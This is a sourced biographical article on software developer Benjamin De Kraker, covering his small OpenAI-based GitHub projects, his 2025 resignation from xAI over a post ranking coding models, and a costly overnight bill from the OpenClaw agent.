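# Benjamin De Kraker: software engineer, former xAI employee and AI commentator

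## Engineering background and early AI projects

Benjamin De Kraker is a US-based software developer who writes small programs that use commercial AI models and posts about AI on X as @BenjaminDEKR. He worked on the human data team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He is best known for resigning in February 2025 because, by his account, xAI had told him to delete a post ranking AI models by coding ability. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025) quotes his announcement at length.

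Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released the first version of its main product, Grok, at the end of that year. Grok is both a family of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write) and the chatbot that runs on them. Musk wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot and presented Grok as an answer to its competitors' blunders, according to a June report in Fortune (2024). The company was still small at that point, with around 100 employees by the data firm PitchBook's estimate, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already established in the market. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Six of the twelve founding members had left by then, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk has also owned X, formerly Twitter, since 2022, so he owned both De Kraker's employer and the site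 where De Kraker posted about it.

De Kraker's GitHub page, under the username bdekraker, is the best evidence of what he did before xAI. In June 2024 he described his current work there as "Building ChatGPT Plugins and AI experiments" and listed his interests as tech, languages, scuba and aviation. He gave his location as the United States, linked to a Medium blog, an X account and a LinkedIn profile, and pinned two projects, WebcamGPT-Vision and Voice-Activity-Detection-JS.

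He listed no school or employer, and there is no known published account of his education or any job he held before xAI. Windows Central uses "engineer" in its headline but doesn't describe his earlier career. The remaining evidence is two small public projects, a thin basis for judging anyone's engineering, since many professional programmers publish no code. They do show what he liked to build and was willing to publish under his name.

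De Kraker named none of his ChatGPT plugins on the profile, and no known plugin has his name on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced plugins in March of that year as tools that help ChatGPT get up-to-date information, run computations or use third-party services. A developer put a web service online with a written description of what it could do. ChatGPT received the description with the user's question, and could send the service a request and use the reply in its answer. De Kraker's profile was out of date on this point by the summer of 2024. HighwayofLife noted in *Awesome ChatGPT Plugins* that May that OpenAI had effectively replaced plugins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for themselves. He probably wrote the line about plugins in 2023 or early 2024 and left it there.

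### WebcamGPT-Vision

WebcamGPT-Vision is a web page that takes a picture with the user's webcam and shows a description of it written by an OpenAI model. It depends on OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a set of rules that lets one program use another. AI companies sell access to their models through APIs. The developer's program sends a request with a secret key that identifies the customer, and the company's computers run the model, return the answer and charge the customer's account.

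On 6 November 2023 OpenAI added image input to this service, under the model name gpt-4-vision-preview. Outside developers could now send GPT-4 a picture along with their text, and De Kraker's app is a very direct use of that. It works as follows:

1. The user opens the page and lets the browser use the camera.
2. The user clicks "Capture", and the page takes a single still image from the webcam.
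3. The page sends the image to a small server program, which forwards it to OpenAI with the key.
4. The model returns a description in ordinary sentences, and the page shows it below the image.

De Kraker wrote the server program in three versions, for PHP, Node.js and Python with the Flask framework, so that people could run it on whichever kind of server they already had. SourcePulse's *WebcamGPT-Vision* lists all three and says that anyone installing the app must supply their own OpenAI key. Apps like this usually go through a server to keep the key private. Any visitor can read the code that runs in a browser, so a key placed there would let strangers run up charges on the owner's account.

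SourcePulse describes the app as processing "live webcam feeds", but the model receives only snapshots from the live camera. Cost would have been a good reason for that design, whether or not it was De Kraker's. OpenAI charged $0.00765 for an image of 1080 by 1080 pixels, the same price as 765 tokens of text input. Tokens, which are often parts of words, are the units AI companies use to measure and bill model use. Each click therefore cost less than a cent, plus a little for the text of the answer. Sending one frame every second would have cost about $27.50 an hour.

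OpenAI's model does all of the image recognition. De Kraker's code handles the camera, the button, the request and the display. He timed the project well, but it is small. In an early snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *WebcamGPT-Vision* gives the size of the whole repository (the project's folder on GitHub) as 34.2 kilobytes.

The earliest dated trace of the project is from 8 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's launch, when Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) ranked it fifth among ten trending GitHub projects. It had 112 stars, which are user bookmarks that developers treat as a rough measure of interest. The app can't work without the image service, so he almost certainly got it working within those two days. The same list includes other projects built on OpenAI's release, among them a collection of experiments with the new image input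 and a script that makes two AI assistants talk to each other through another service launched on 6 November. Some of the 112 stars surely reflect excitement about the release more than anything particular to De Kraker's code.

The later numbers fit that reading. Ecosyste.ms recorded 127 stars and 15 forks, which are copies that other GitHub users make in order to change them. By April 2026 SourcePulse counted 286 stars, so the project had collected about two fifths of them in its first two days. It had gained none in the previous month. SourcePulse placed it in the "top 91.6%" of the projects it tracks, which is near the bottom.

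The licence seems to have come later than the code. An early Ecosyste.ms snapshot shows no licence, and without one other programmers have no general permission to reuse the code. SourcePulse lists the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

WebcamGPT-Vision has probably stopped working in its original form. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would withdraw gpt-4-vision-preview, according to the notice quoted by saket424 in *gpt-4-vision-preview is no longer a valid model*. After the withdrawal, requests that named the old model returned an error. The maker of an iPhone app that wrote text from product photos reports the same error in *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. De Kraker last changed WebcamGPT-Vision before the withdrawal, about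 two years before SourcePulse listed it in April 2026. Nobody seems to have reported that his app failed, so its failure is an inference. The repair may be as small as putting a newer model's name in the code.

De Kraker's app led to at least one other project. NickHaught's *ACM-WebcamGPT*, a webcam app "inspired by WebcamGPT-Vision", does the same job using TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with stricter checks, and React, a library for building web pages. Much of the readme, the introductory file that comes with the code, is for beginners. It explains version control, recommends making a folder for one's projects and links to a ten-minute video on React. "ACM" probably refers to the Association for Computing Machinery, which has many student chapters, though NickHaught does not spell it out. De Kraker's original may be most useful as a first lesson in using an AI model from a web page,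 because it has only one button and makes one request.

Roboflow, a computer vision company, has an unrelated project with nearly the same name: webcamGPT, a Python program for chatting about a video stream. Ecosyste.ms' *webcamGPT* dates the project's creation to 21:46 Universal Time on 6 November 2023, 46 minutes after OpenAI was due to start switching on the new features. Several people evidently had the idea of pointing a webcam at GPT-4 that week. Roboflow's project had 253 stars by October 2024.

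### Voice-Activity-Detection-JS

The other pinned project uses the microphone for voice activity detection, which means determining from moment to moment whether someone is speaking, but not what they are saying. On his profile, bdekraker describes the project as real-time detection in the browser, written in JavaScript with the Web Audio API (the browser's built-in tools for handling sound), and as a "modular and easily expandable" template for adding voice-triggered functions to a web application. He had published it by June 2024.

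So the code takes live sound from the microphone and produces a trigger that other developers can use however they like. De Kraker doesn't say in that description how the code decides that a sound is speech. His mention of the Web Audio API doesn't settle this, because the API provides both the raw sound wave and a breakdown of it by frequency, and speech detectors can use either.

The simplest speech detectors measure loudness. A microphone delivers sound as a series of numbers, usually more than 40,000 a second, each recording how far the wave is from its resting point. The program takes a short slice, squares the numbers, averages them and takes the square root. The result, the root mean square, measures the slice's loudness. If it is above a fixed threshold, the program counts the slice as speech. webrtcHacks describes a JavaScript library called hark, which instead splits each slice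 into its frequencies and uses the strongest one as its measure of volume. Hark also requires the volume to stay above the threshold for a number of milliseconds before it registers the start of speech, so a click or a tap on the desk is less likely to trigger it.

A program can use the detected start and end of an utterance in several ways. Micdrop, an open-source library for spoken conversations with AI, sends sound to the server only between those two points, leaving out the silence. It also stops the assistant's voice once it confirms that the user is speaking, so the user can interrupt. De Kraker's phrase "voice-triggered functionality" would cover uses like these, though he gives no examples in the description.

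A speech detector that relies on loudness makes predictable errors. A fan or passing traffic can keep the sound level above the threshold when nobody is talking. If the developer raises the threshold to cope with the noise, the detector misses quiet speakers. Requiring a longer stretch of sound before triggering reduces false alarms, but it delays the response, and a program that only starts recording at the trigger loses the first syllable. The program also has to wait through some silence at the end of an utterance to be sure that the speaker has finished and not just paused. According to Micdrop, this wait is usually the longest delay in live transcription, longer than the model takes to return the text.

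More elaborate rules bring only limited improvement. The GitHub project *vad-audio-worklet*, another small detector for the browser, uses a method that Mohammad Moattar and Mahdi Homayoonpoor published in 2010. It combines loudness with two measures of how the sound is spread across frequencies, because a voice concentrates its energy at certain pitches while noise tends to spread it out. The project's developer still reports many false positives and refers people who want something more robust to a different library, built around a trained neural network.

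If De Kraker's template uses a plain volume threshold, which is common in small browser projects, it has all of these weaknesses. Whatever method he chose, a television or a colleague on the phone can trigger the detector as easily as the user can because, as Micdrop points out, voice activity detectors react to any voice in the room. Micdrop addresses this by first running another detector that listens for a particular phrase.

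## Work at xAI and the February 2025 resignation

At xAI, De Kraker worked on the human data team, which writes, labels and grades material used to train Grok. A language model first learns from a vast amount of existing text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue a piece of writing, but it isn't yet a dependable assistant. Staff write good answers for it to imitate, choose the better of two answers it has produced, and mark its mistakes. Engineers use these examples and judgements to train it further.

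xAI's *Business Expert*, an advert for a human resources specialist to join the team, describes the job as creating datasets and labelling data in several formats alongside technical staff. xAI's name for the people who do this work is "AI tutors". The company offered tutors remote, full-time, six-month contracts at $35 to $65 an hour, according to Business Insider, and looked for speakers of languages from Korean to Persian. By June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts who trained Grok on subjects from finance to science, as Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports.

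De Kraker was one of many people in this operation. Muchai's *Delete or get fired* cites internal Slack records that put the number of tutors at over 900 around the time he left, about nine times PitchBook's June 2024 estimate of the whole company's headcount. Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok* reports roughly 1,500 tutors by September 2025, overseen by a human data management team.

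Most reports call De Kraker an engineer. He called himself a "low-level employee" in his resignation post and "very low level" in a later reply, both of which TechIssuesToday quotes. He may have been a junior engineer, since he was already a software developer. But there is no known public record of his job title, and his membership of the human data team doesn't show what it was, because the team's work ranged from grading answers to managing the graders. The title has some bearing on the dispute because "engineer" suggests someone who helped to build the model and saw its test results, and there is no evidence that De Kraker did.

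De Kraker said he had spent most of his time on one feature of Grok, with "a really hard-working team". He wouldn't name the feature because that would be "actual" confidential information, but he said he might once it came out.

His start date is also unknown. His GitHub profile didn't mention xAI in June 2024, but he had left other parts of that profile out of date. Business Insider found from LinkedIn profiles that several tutors started in August and September that year. De Kraker may have joined then too, but that is only a guess from the hiring pattern.

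### The ranking post

On 8 February 2025 De Kraker posted a list of AI models on X, ordered by how good he thought they were at writing code. He headed it as the current ranking and added "my opinion" in brackets. Windows Central reproduces the list in this order:

| Model | Company | De Kraker's note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT o1-pro | OpenAI | "all kind of tied", with the next two |
| o1 | OpenAI | |
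| o3-mini | OpenAI | |
| Grok 3 | xAI | "expected, tbd" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | |
| Grok 2 | xAI | |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Series | Google | might belong higher, and would probably move up |

The three models at the top are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. This helps a great deal with programming. De Kraker marked Grok 3 "tbd" ("to be determined") because xAI had not yet released it. He gave no test scores and didn't say how he had compared the other models.

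De Kraker ranked Grok 3 fairly favorably, expecting it to beat five of the other eight entries on the list, including the best-known models from Anthropic and Google. He later pointed this out himself, writing that "Beating Claude 3.5 at code would make it very good." He ranked Grok 2, the model xAI's customers were using, second from the bottom.

### The demand and the resignation

Four days later, on 12 February, De Kraker announced on X that he had resigned that night. He wrote that xAI had told him to delete the ranking post or "face being fired" because he had acknowledged Grok 3's existence. He said that xAI, in its "official demand", treated even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential information, which he called absurd.

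He wrote that he "thought about just deleting the damn thing" but decided that once he started giving up mild opinions, it would be hard to stop. He said that leaving made him very sad, that he still hoped Musk and xAI would win, and that he would "get another job, or build one".

Musk replied the same day, "That's weird". De Kraker agreed that it was "pretty weird", according to Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk's AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*. In its headline, Windows Central took Musk to mean that it was weird for xAI to force an engineer out over a model whose existence was already public. That is the natural reading, and it would suggest that he hadn't known about the demand, but the reply is so short that he could also have meant that the story sounded odd to him. He didn't confirm or deny any of it. Al-Sibai found no further news of the case and inferred that either Musk had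 not got De Kraker his job back or De Kraker had refused to return.

Everything known about the demand comes from De Kraker, who quoted only a few words of it and didn't say who sent it, when it arrived or whether it was in writing. TechIssuesToday found no statement from xAI or Musk when it published the story, before Musk's reply, and xAI doesn't seem to have issued one since.

His account is probably right in outline. He made the accusation publicly, under his own name, on a site that xAI's owner runs and uses constantly, and the owner replied without disputing it. Anyone could also compare his description of the ranking post with the post itself. The details are less certain, because people in a dispute choose which parts of the other side's message to repeat. xAI's full reasons might look more sensible than the version he gave.

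### Errors in press reports

De Kraker resigned under threat of dismissal, but several headlines misreported this. Al-Sibai's headline says that xAI "sacked" him, while the article says that the company forced him to resign. MSPoweruser's *The irony* says "fired by Elon Musk" in its headline but correctly reports that he resigned. There is no evidence that Musk was involved before his reply. Windows Central writes that De Kraker "lost his job", which could also describe a dismissal. "Forced to resign" is defensible, but he could have deleted the post and stayed.

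Some sources also give the wrong date. Muchai puts the announcement on 12 January, almost four weeks before De Kraker wrote the ranking post. This must be a slip for February, because Muchai writes in the same article that Musk and a group of investors had made their $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI "on Monday", which was 10 February. Some descriptions of De Kraker place the resignation in 2024. The dates on the posts rule that out, as does the ranking's inclusion of o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of January 2025.

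### Was Grok 3 confidential?

Grok 3's existence was not a secret. When xAI (2024) announced a $6 billion funding round on 23 December, it wrote that Grok 3, its most powerful model yet, "is currently training". Musk then posted that the model was coming soon and that xAI had finished pretraining it with ten times the computing power of Grok 2, as Shilov reports in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. BitDegree's *xAI Engineer Resigns After Refusing to Delete AI Model Ranking Post* dates this to 3 January. De Kraker cited xAI's announcement and Musk's posts in his defence, and he was right on this point. If xAI's complaint was that he had revealed Grok 3's existence, it was mistaken.

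It's harder to say whether he broke a rule. Windows Central states that Grok 3's existence was not under a nondisclosure agreement because xAI had already acknowledged it, but that doesn't quite follow, since the terms of De Kraker's agreement are not public. Such agreements commonly exclude information that is already public, which would help him. But a company can also forbid its staff to discuss unreleased products at all and leave announcements to its chief executive and its website. An X user named Shiraz Akmal suggested that De Kraker might have breached confidentiality by discussing unreleased projects. De Kraker answered by pointing to xAI's official posts, which are good evidence that he didn't leak a secret but don't show that he was allowed to discuss the model.

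xAI had a better case for objecting to the expected ranking than the one De Kraker attributes to it. The company had said that Grok 3 was coming, but not that it would probably be worse at code than three models OpenAI already sold. A stranger's guess to that effect would have revealed nothing, but when someone who works on Grok makes the same guess, readers may reasonably wonder whether he has seen the model perform.

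His job made this more plausible. Grok 3's pretraining had finished by early January, so by February xAI was probably in the later stage of training, when the human data team grades the model's answers. A member of that team could have been reading Grok 3's attempts at code that week. There is no evidence that De Kraker was, and he wrote that he didn't know how the model would compare with its rivals. But readers of the original post couldn't tell whether he had seen the model's work.

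De Kraker's resignation post gives the disputed words as "Grok 3 (TBD)" and "Grok 3 – TBD", but the original post has "expected, tbd". The omission matters because "expected" is a forecast, which could pass for inside information, whereas by writing "tbd" he only admitted that he didn't know. His defence deals mostly with the harmless "tbd". He may have shortened the phrase for convenience, or xAI may have used the shorter version in its demand.

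Grok 3's release offers a rough check on whether De Kraker was passing on real results. xAI published *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) on 19 February, a week after he resigned, and claimed significant improvements in coding. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro on a coding test, which agrees with De Kraker's ranking. But xAI had also trained a reasoning version, mainly on mathematics and coding problems, which beat o3-mini, a model he had ranked above Grok 3. His guess was therefore somewhat too low, at least on this test, and someone who had seen the reasoning version's scores would probably have ranked Grok 3 higher. This is weak evidence that he had no inside results to leak, though his managers couldn't have used it when they were deciding what to do about the post.

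### Employer's interests and free speech

Some critics objected on grounds other than confidentiality. BitDegree quotes an X user who argued that an employee who puts a competitor above his own company's unreleased product, "in any way whatsoever", can damage the launch, the company's reputation and its sales. This seems to be the better argument against De Kraker, because it holds even if he neither knew nor revealed anything confidential. Writing "my opinion" made clear that he wasn't speaking for xAI, but it doesn't answer this argument, since people are interested in an employee's opinion of his company's product precisely because he works there.

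On 13 February, the day after the resignation, Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai by video that Grok 3 outperformed everything released so far and that at times he thought it was "scary smart", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). Musk thus said far more about the unreleased model's performance than De Kraker had, though a chief executive can choose to do that on the company's behalf and a junior employee usually can't. xAI was about to present Grok 3 as the best model in the world, so it had an obvious reason to dislike an employee's list that ranked the model fourth.

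The list probably could not have done much harm. It was one line in a casual post, it clearly warned that Grok 3's position was provisional, and it put Grok 3 ahead of most of its competitors. The threat of dismissal drew far more attention to the ranking than De Kraker could have expected, and some articles reprinted it in full. xAI could have resolved the inside-information problem by asking him to add that he had no knowledge of Grok 3's results, but nothing in his account indicates that it did.

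De Kraker accepted that xAI was entitled to make the demand. When people on X pressed him on this, he replied, "Oh I didn't say they didn't have the RIGHT to do it", and said he had called the demand absurd and resigned. He made no legal claim. The US First Amendment restricts the government and gives an employee no general protection against a private employer. His free speech argument was that xAI was being inconsistent. He found it disappointing that the company, whose leaders "supposedly champion free speech", had threatened to dismiss someone over a mild opinion.

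MSPoweruser notes that Musk presented his $44 billion purchase of Twitter as a way to protect free speech, and Al-Sibai treats the resignation as further evidence that his "free speech absolutism" seldom holds up in practice. The charge has some merit, but the evidence against Musk himself is thin, since he may have learned of the demand from De Kraker's post. The evidence is stronger against xAI's managers, who, if De Kraker's account is right, threatened to dismiss him over a remark they could have ignored. Musk's later inaction also counts slightly against him, because he owned the company and had called the episode weird.

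### The guess about the real reason

The confidentiality complaint made so little sense to De Kraker that he wondered whether xAI was really angry that he hadn't ranked Grok 3 higher. "Maybe. Probably", he wrote. Al-Sibai also suspected that the low ranking had prompted the threat. Another X user, Berk Sozer, claimed that the company had wanted De Kraker to declare Grok 3 the best model ever and had made up a reason to suppress criticism. De Kraker called that "possible and also ridiculous".

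De Kraker offered this as a guess. Musk's boast in Dubai gives it some support, since the ranking contradicted what the company's owner was about to say publicly. The treatment of Grok 2 is evidence against it. De Kraker had ranked Grok 2, which people could already pay for, eighth out of nine, below Grok 3, yet he reported no complaint about that. A manager who was only applying a rule against mentioning unreleased products would have objected to the line about Grok 3 but not the one about Grok 2, which is what De Kraker describes.

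The demand may also have come from a broader dislike of staff posting about Grok. De Kraker said in 2026 that his supervisor at xAI had once reprimanded him for asking his followers how to improve Grok (Sherry, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'*). If that is accurate, managers had objected to his posts even when he wasn't ranking anything, and Grok 3's position on the list may have mattered less than he suspected.

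## Work and public commentary after xAI

When De Kraker left xAI in February 2025, he wrote that he would find another job or build one. By March 2026 he was working on AI-powered training aids for the Naval Welding Institute, according to Sherry, who covered his posts for Inc. magazine. Sherry doesn't say when De Kraker started or whether he was on the staff. No known independent report describes any other job or software project of his in the thirteen months between.

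The institute trains people for shipbuilding and other heavy manufacturing, and supports students of nondestructive testing, which means looking for hidden flaws in a part without damaging it. Kristoffer Jones launched the institute in Philadelphia in 2019, when naval work was growing and experienced welders and inspectors were retiring, according to a promotional profile, Innovations of the World's *Naval Welding Institute*. The profile does not mention De Kraker or AI. In it, Jones says "You can't fast-track mastery" in work this precise, because people learn beside professionals who know the standards. De Kraker's training aids therefore seem more likely to supplement the instructors than to replace them, but no public description of the aids is known.

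### Audience on X

Journalists have covered De Kraker's posts about AI models, his use of AI tools and his complaints about xAI. They reported on the ranking post and his resignation in February 2025, his bill from an AI agent in February 2026 and his criticism of xAI's managers in March 2026.

None of this coverage gives a dated follower count, so it doesn't show how fast his audience grew or which event added the most followers. His resignation must have brought him attention, but he already had followers, since he says he asked them for ideas about Grok while he worked at xAI. His post about the AI agent also seems to have spread because of its subject. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* calls him a "tech enthusiast" and doesn't mention xAI.

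### The OpenClaw bill

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses a language model to do tasks on the user's own computer. Willison (2026) found from the history of its code that the project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and later became Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Users instruct the agent through chat messages, and it keeps its notes and memory in text files on their disk. The language model can run on the same machine or be a commercial one that the user pays for by the token.

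OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a periodic check for anything that needs doing, whereas a chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the agent reads a checklist from a file every 30 minutes by default and decides whether to act. It then either messages the user or quietly confirms that everything is fine. The language model makes this decision but keeps no memory between requests, so by default OpenClaw sends it the whole conversation so far, along with instructions and notes, at every check. A check with nothing to report can therefore cost as much as a real task.

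A Notebookcheck article from 4 February 2026 describes a user who ran OpenClaw overnight with Claude Opus, an expensive Anthropic model. Each check was essentially to see whether it was daytime yet. It sent about 120,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and cost about $0.75. After about 25 checks, the user had spent $18.75.

Notebookcheck doesn't name this user. It cites De Kraker only for the claim that conversations and complex tasks can easily add another $20 a day. *Cost Management*, a guide for OpenClaw users, says the overnight bill was De Kraker's. It gives the same price per check, half-hour interval and question about daytime, and says the heartbeat drained his entire $20 balance. The two accounts almost certainly describe one incident. If so, the $20 may be the total for the night, with $18.75 for the checks and a little over a dollar for everything else, and Notebookcheck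 may have mistaken it for a separate daily cost. Neither source quotes enough of De Kraker's post to settle this.

De Kraker lost about $20, and the larger figures are other people's projections from that night. At $0.75 each, 48 checks a day (one every 30 minutes) cost $36. That comes to $252 a week, which Notebookcheck rounds to $250, and $1,080 over 30 days, the monthly figure in *Cost Management*. If De Kraker had prepaid for his API use, as the word "balance" suggests, he couldn't have lost much more before noticing.

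Both projections assume that every check, day and night, sends 120,000 tokens. That is probably too high for someone who rarely uses the agent. According to *Cost Management*, OpenClaw by default starts a fresh session at four each morning, so the next checks send much less conversation. A heavy user would build up a long conversation again during the day. The projections are best read as the cost of leaving a very long conversation open.

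De Kraker's loss was also small compared with what other OpenClaw users spent. Notebookcheck reports that the German magazine c't spent over $100 in one day of testing, and some users said they were paying $8 every half hour for their agents to read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Those agents were processing something, whereas De Kraker's case drew attention because he had paid for a night in which the agent did nothing useful. His own WebcamGPT-Vision had incurred charges only after a user clicked.

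#### Why each check cost 75 cents

*Cost Management* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens, so 120,000 tokens should cost $0.60. Caching probably explains the other 15 cents. Anthropic can store a customer's input for reuse, and it charges 25% more for input that it stores, which raises $0.60 to $0.75. If the customer sends the same text again before the stored copy expires, Anthropic charges only a tenth of the normal price. OpenClaw uses caching automatically, but by default it keeps the text for only five minutes. The checks were half an hour apart, so the copy had always expired by the next one. If it had still been there, each check would have cost about six cents, plus the cost of the answer.

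A feature intended to save money was therefore probably making De Kraker's checks slightly more expensive. The model's answers could also account for the difference, but they would have had to average 6,000 tokens each, which is long for a check on whether it was still night.

#### Configuration and remedies

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* attributes $20 overnight bills like this one to "a misconfigured heartbeat", which puts too much of the blame on the user. The 30-minute interval and the full conversation were both defaults, as *Cost Management* points out, and so was the use of one model for everything. De Kraker could have chosen a cheaper model or limited the hours, and an experienced developer might have thought to check. But anyone who installed OpenClaw with an Opus key and changed nothing else would have had the same problem.

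OpenClaw's documentation as of July 2026 lists several ways to reduce the cost. The most effective is to run each check in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, which cuts the input from about 100,000 tokens to 2,000–5,000. Users can also use a cheaper model just for the checks. The table estimates what De Kraker's night would have cost with some of these changes, using the prices in *Cost Management* and assuming that cost is proportional to tokens.

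| Settings | Approximate cost of the night |
| --- | --- |
| Opus, full conversation, every 30 minutes | $18.75 |
| The same, but every hour | $9.40 |
| Claude Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, every 30 minutes | $3.75 |
| Opus with a fresh session for each check, every 30 minutes | $0.30 to $0.80 |
| A model on the user's own computer | No API charge |

OpenClaw's "active hours" setting is the obvious way to avoid asking the model whether it is daytime. The user sets a start and end time, and OpenClaw uses the computer's clock to skip every check outside those hours, without contacting the model or incurring a charge. Users can also give each task on the checklist its own interval, and OpenClaw skips the check when no task is due. It also skips the check if the checklist file is empty, but still runs it if the file is missing.

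Most of these savings are optional. The default interval is now an hour for people who connect through certain Anthropic logins, but it is still 30 minutes for everyone else, and the fresh session is off by default. A new user who pays through an ordinary API key and accepts the defaults could still run up an overnight bill like De Kraker's.

### Remarks about xAI in March 2026

On 12 March 2026, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). De Kraker shared it and commented, "some of us tried to alert you." He suspected that people at xAI had hidden many of its basic problems from Musk until very recently.

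He then wrote that the day after he asked his followers on X how to improve Grok, he woke up to "a threatening email from my main supervisor", who told him never to ask for such ideas again. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile* adds that xAI told him to delete the post. He also said that management suspended his X account. If so, the suspension was short or came well before he left, because he posted both the ranking and his resignation.

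The suspension is the most serious part of this story and the hardest to assess. X and xAI had the same owner but were separate companies until they merged in March 2025 (Nolan, 2026), a month after De Kraker resigned. A supervisor at xAI would have needed someone at X to act on the request. That is plausible at Musk's companies, but X could also have suspended the account for its own reasons. Neither Sherry nor Gizmodo reports any confirmation from xAI or X.

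De Kraker complained more broadly that xAI had filled up with "middle managers and busybodies". He called it one of the most "corporate-y" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) places he had ever worked. The coverage includes no examples of either. According to Gizmodo, he also thought the "flat structure" Musk advertised, in which anyone could contribute, was little more than marketing.

xAI was still advertising it a year after he left. In a recruiting post that an earlier Gizmodo article quotes, the xAI engineer Ethan He promised "Flat structure" and "No politics". He was hiring for a research project, though, and De Kraker had worked in an operation with hundreds of tutors, whose work somebody had to assign and check. A company can have few managers among its researchers and many in its data labelling, so both men may have described their own part of xAI accurately.

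De Kraker's claim to have warned Musk has some support. He publicly complained about xAI's managers in his resignation post, and Musk replied to it. That exchange also weakens the idea that managers kept Musk uninformed, since he had known of at least one such complaint for thirteen months. There is no public record of an earlier warning from De Kraker.

Musk was harsher about Grok that month than De Kraker had been in his ranking post. He admitted at a conference that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. He was talking about newer models, so his remarks don't prove De Kraker's ranking right.

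### Other evidence about xAI's management

Many senior people were leaving xAI by then. Of the twelve people who founded it with Musk, only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen were still there in mid-March 2026, and The Decoder counted six departures since January. Nolan reports that the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering had also left over the previous year. When someone on X asked whether the way xAI was run had led founders to quit, De Kraker replied, "It was not random."

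De Kraker was in a poor position to know why people left, because he had left a year earlier after a junior job in one team. The reported reasons for the departures have little to do with middle managers. Guodong Zhang, who had led work on Grok's coding, told colleagues he was leaving after Musk relieved him of his main duties, according to the Financial Times report that Sherry cites. Musk attributed an earlier group of exits to a reorganisation that required "parting ways with some people". Former employees told The Verge that they were frustrated by the company's carelessness about ethics and its slow technical progress, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. One described xAI as "stuck in the catch-up phase".

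These accounts support De Kraker's general view that xAI had serious problems, but they mostly attribute them to Musk's decisions and the company's priorities, while De Kraker blamed people below Musk. He may have been describing only what he saw, since a junior employee deals with supervisors every day and seldom with the owner.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, had a different complaint. In June 2026, days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Citing the complaint, Сизов (2026) reports in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* that he feared Grok could encourage discrimination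 and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In October a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, repeated the warnings about Grok and the claim of wrongful dismissal at a New York City Council hearing, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) in the Korea Daily.

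These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and they don't corroborate De Kraker's story. Both men describe managers who reacted badly to an employee's opinion, but Kim says xAI dismissed him for safety warnings, whereas De Kraker resigned over a public post and made no safety complaint. De Kraker thought xAI controlled its staff too tightly, while Kim thinks it took too little care over what Grok might do.
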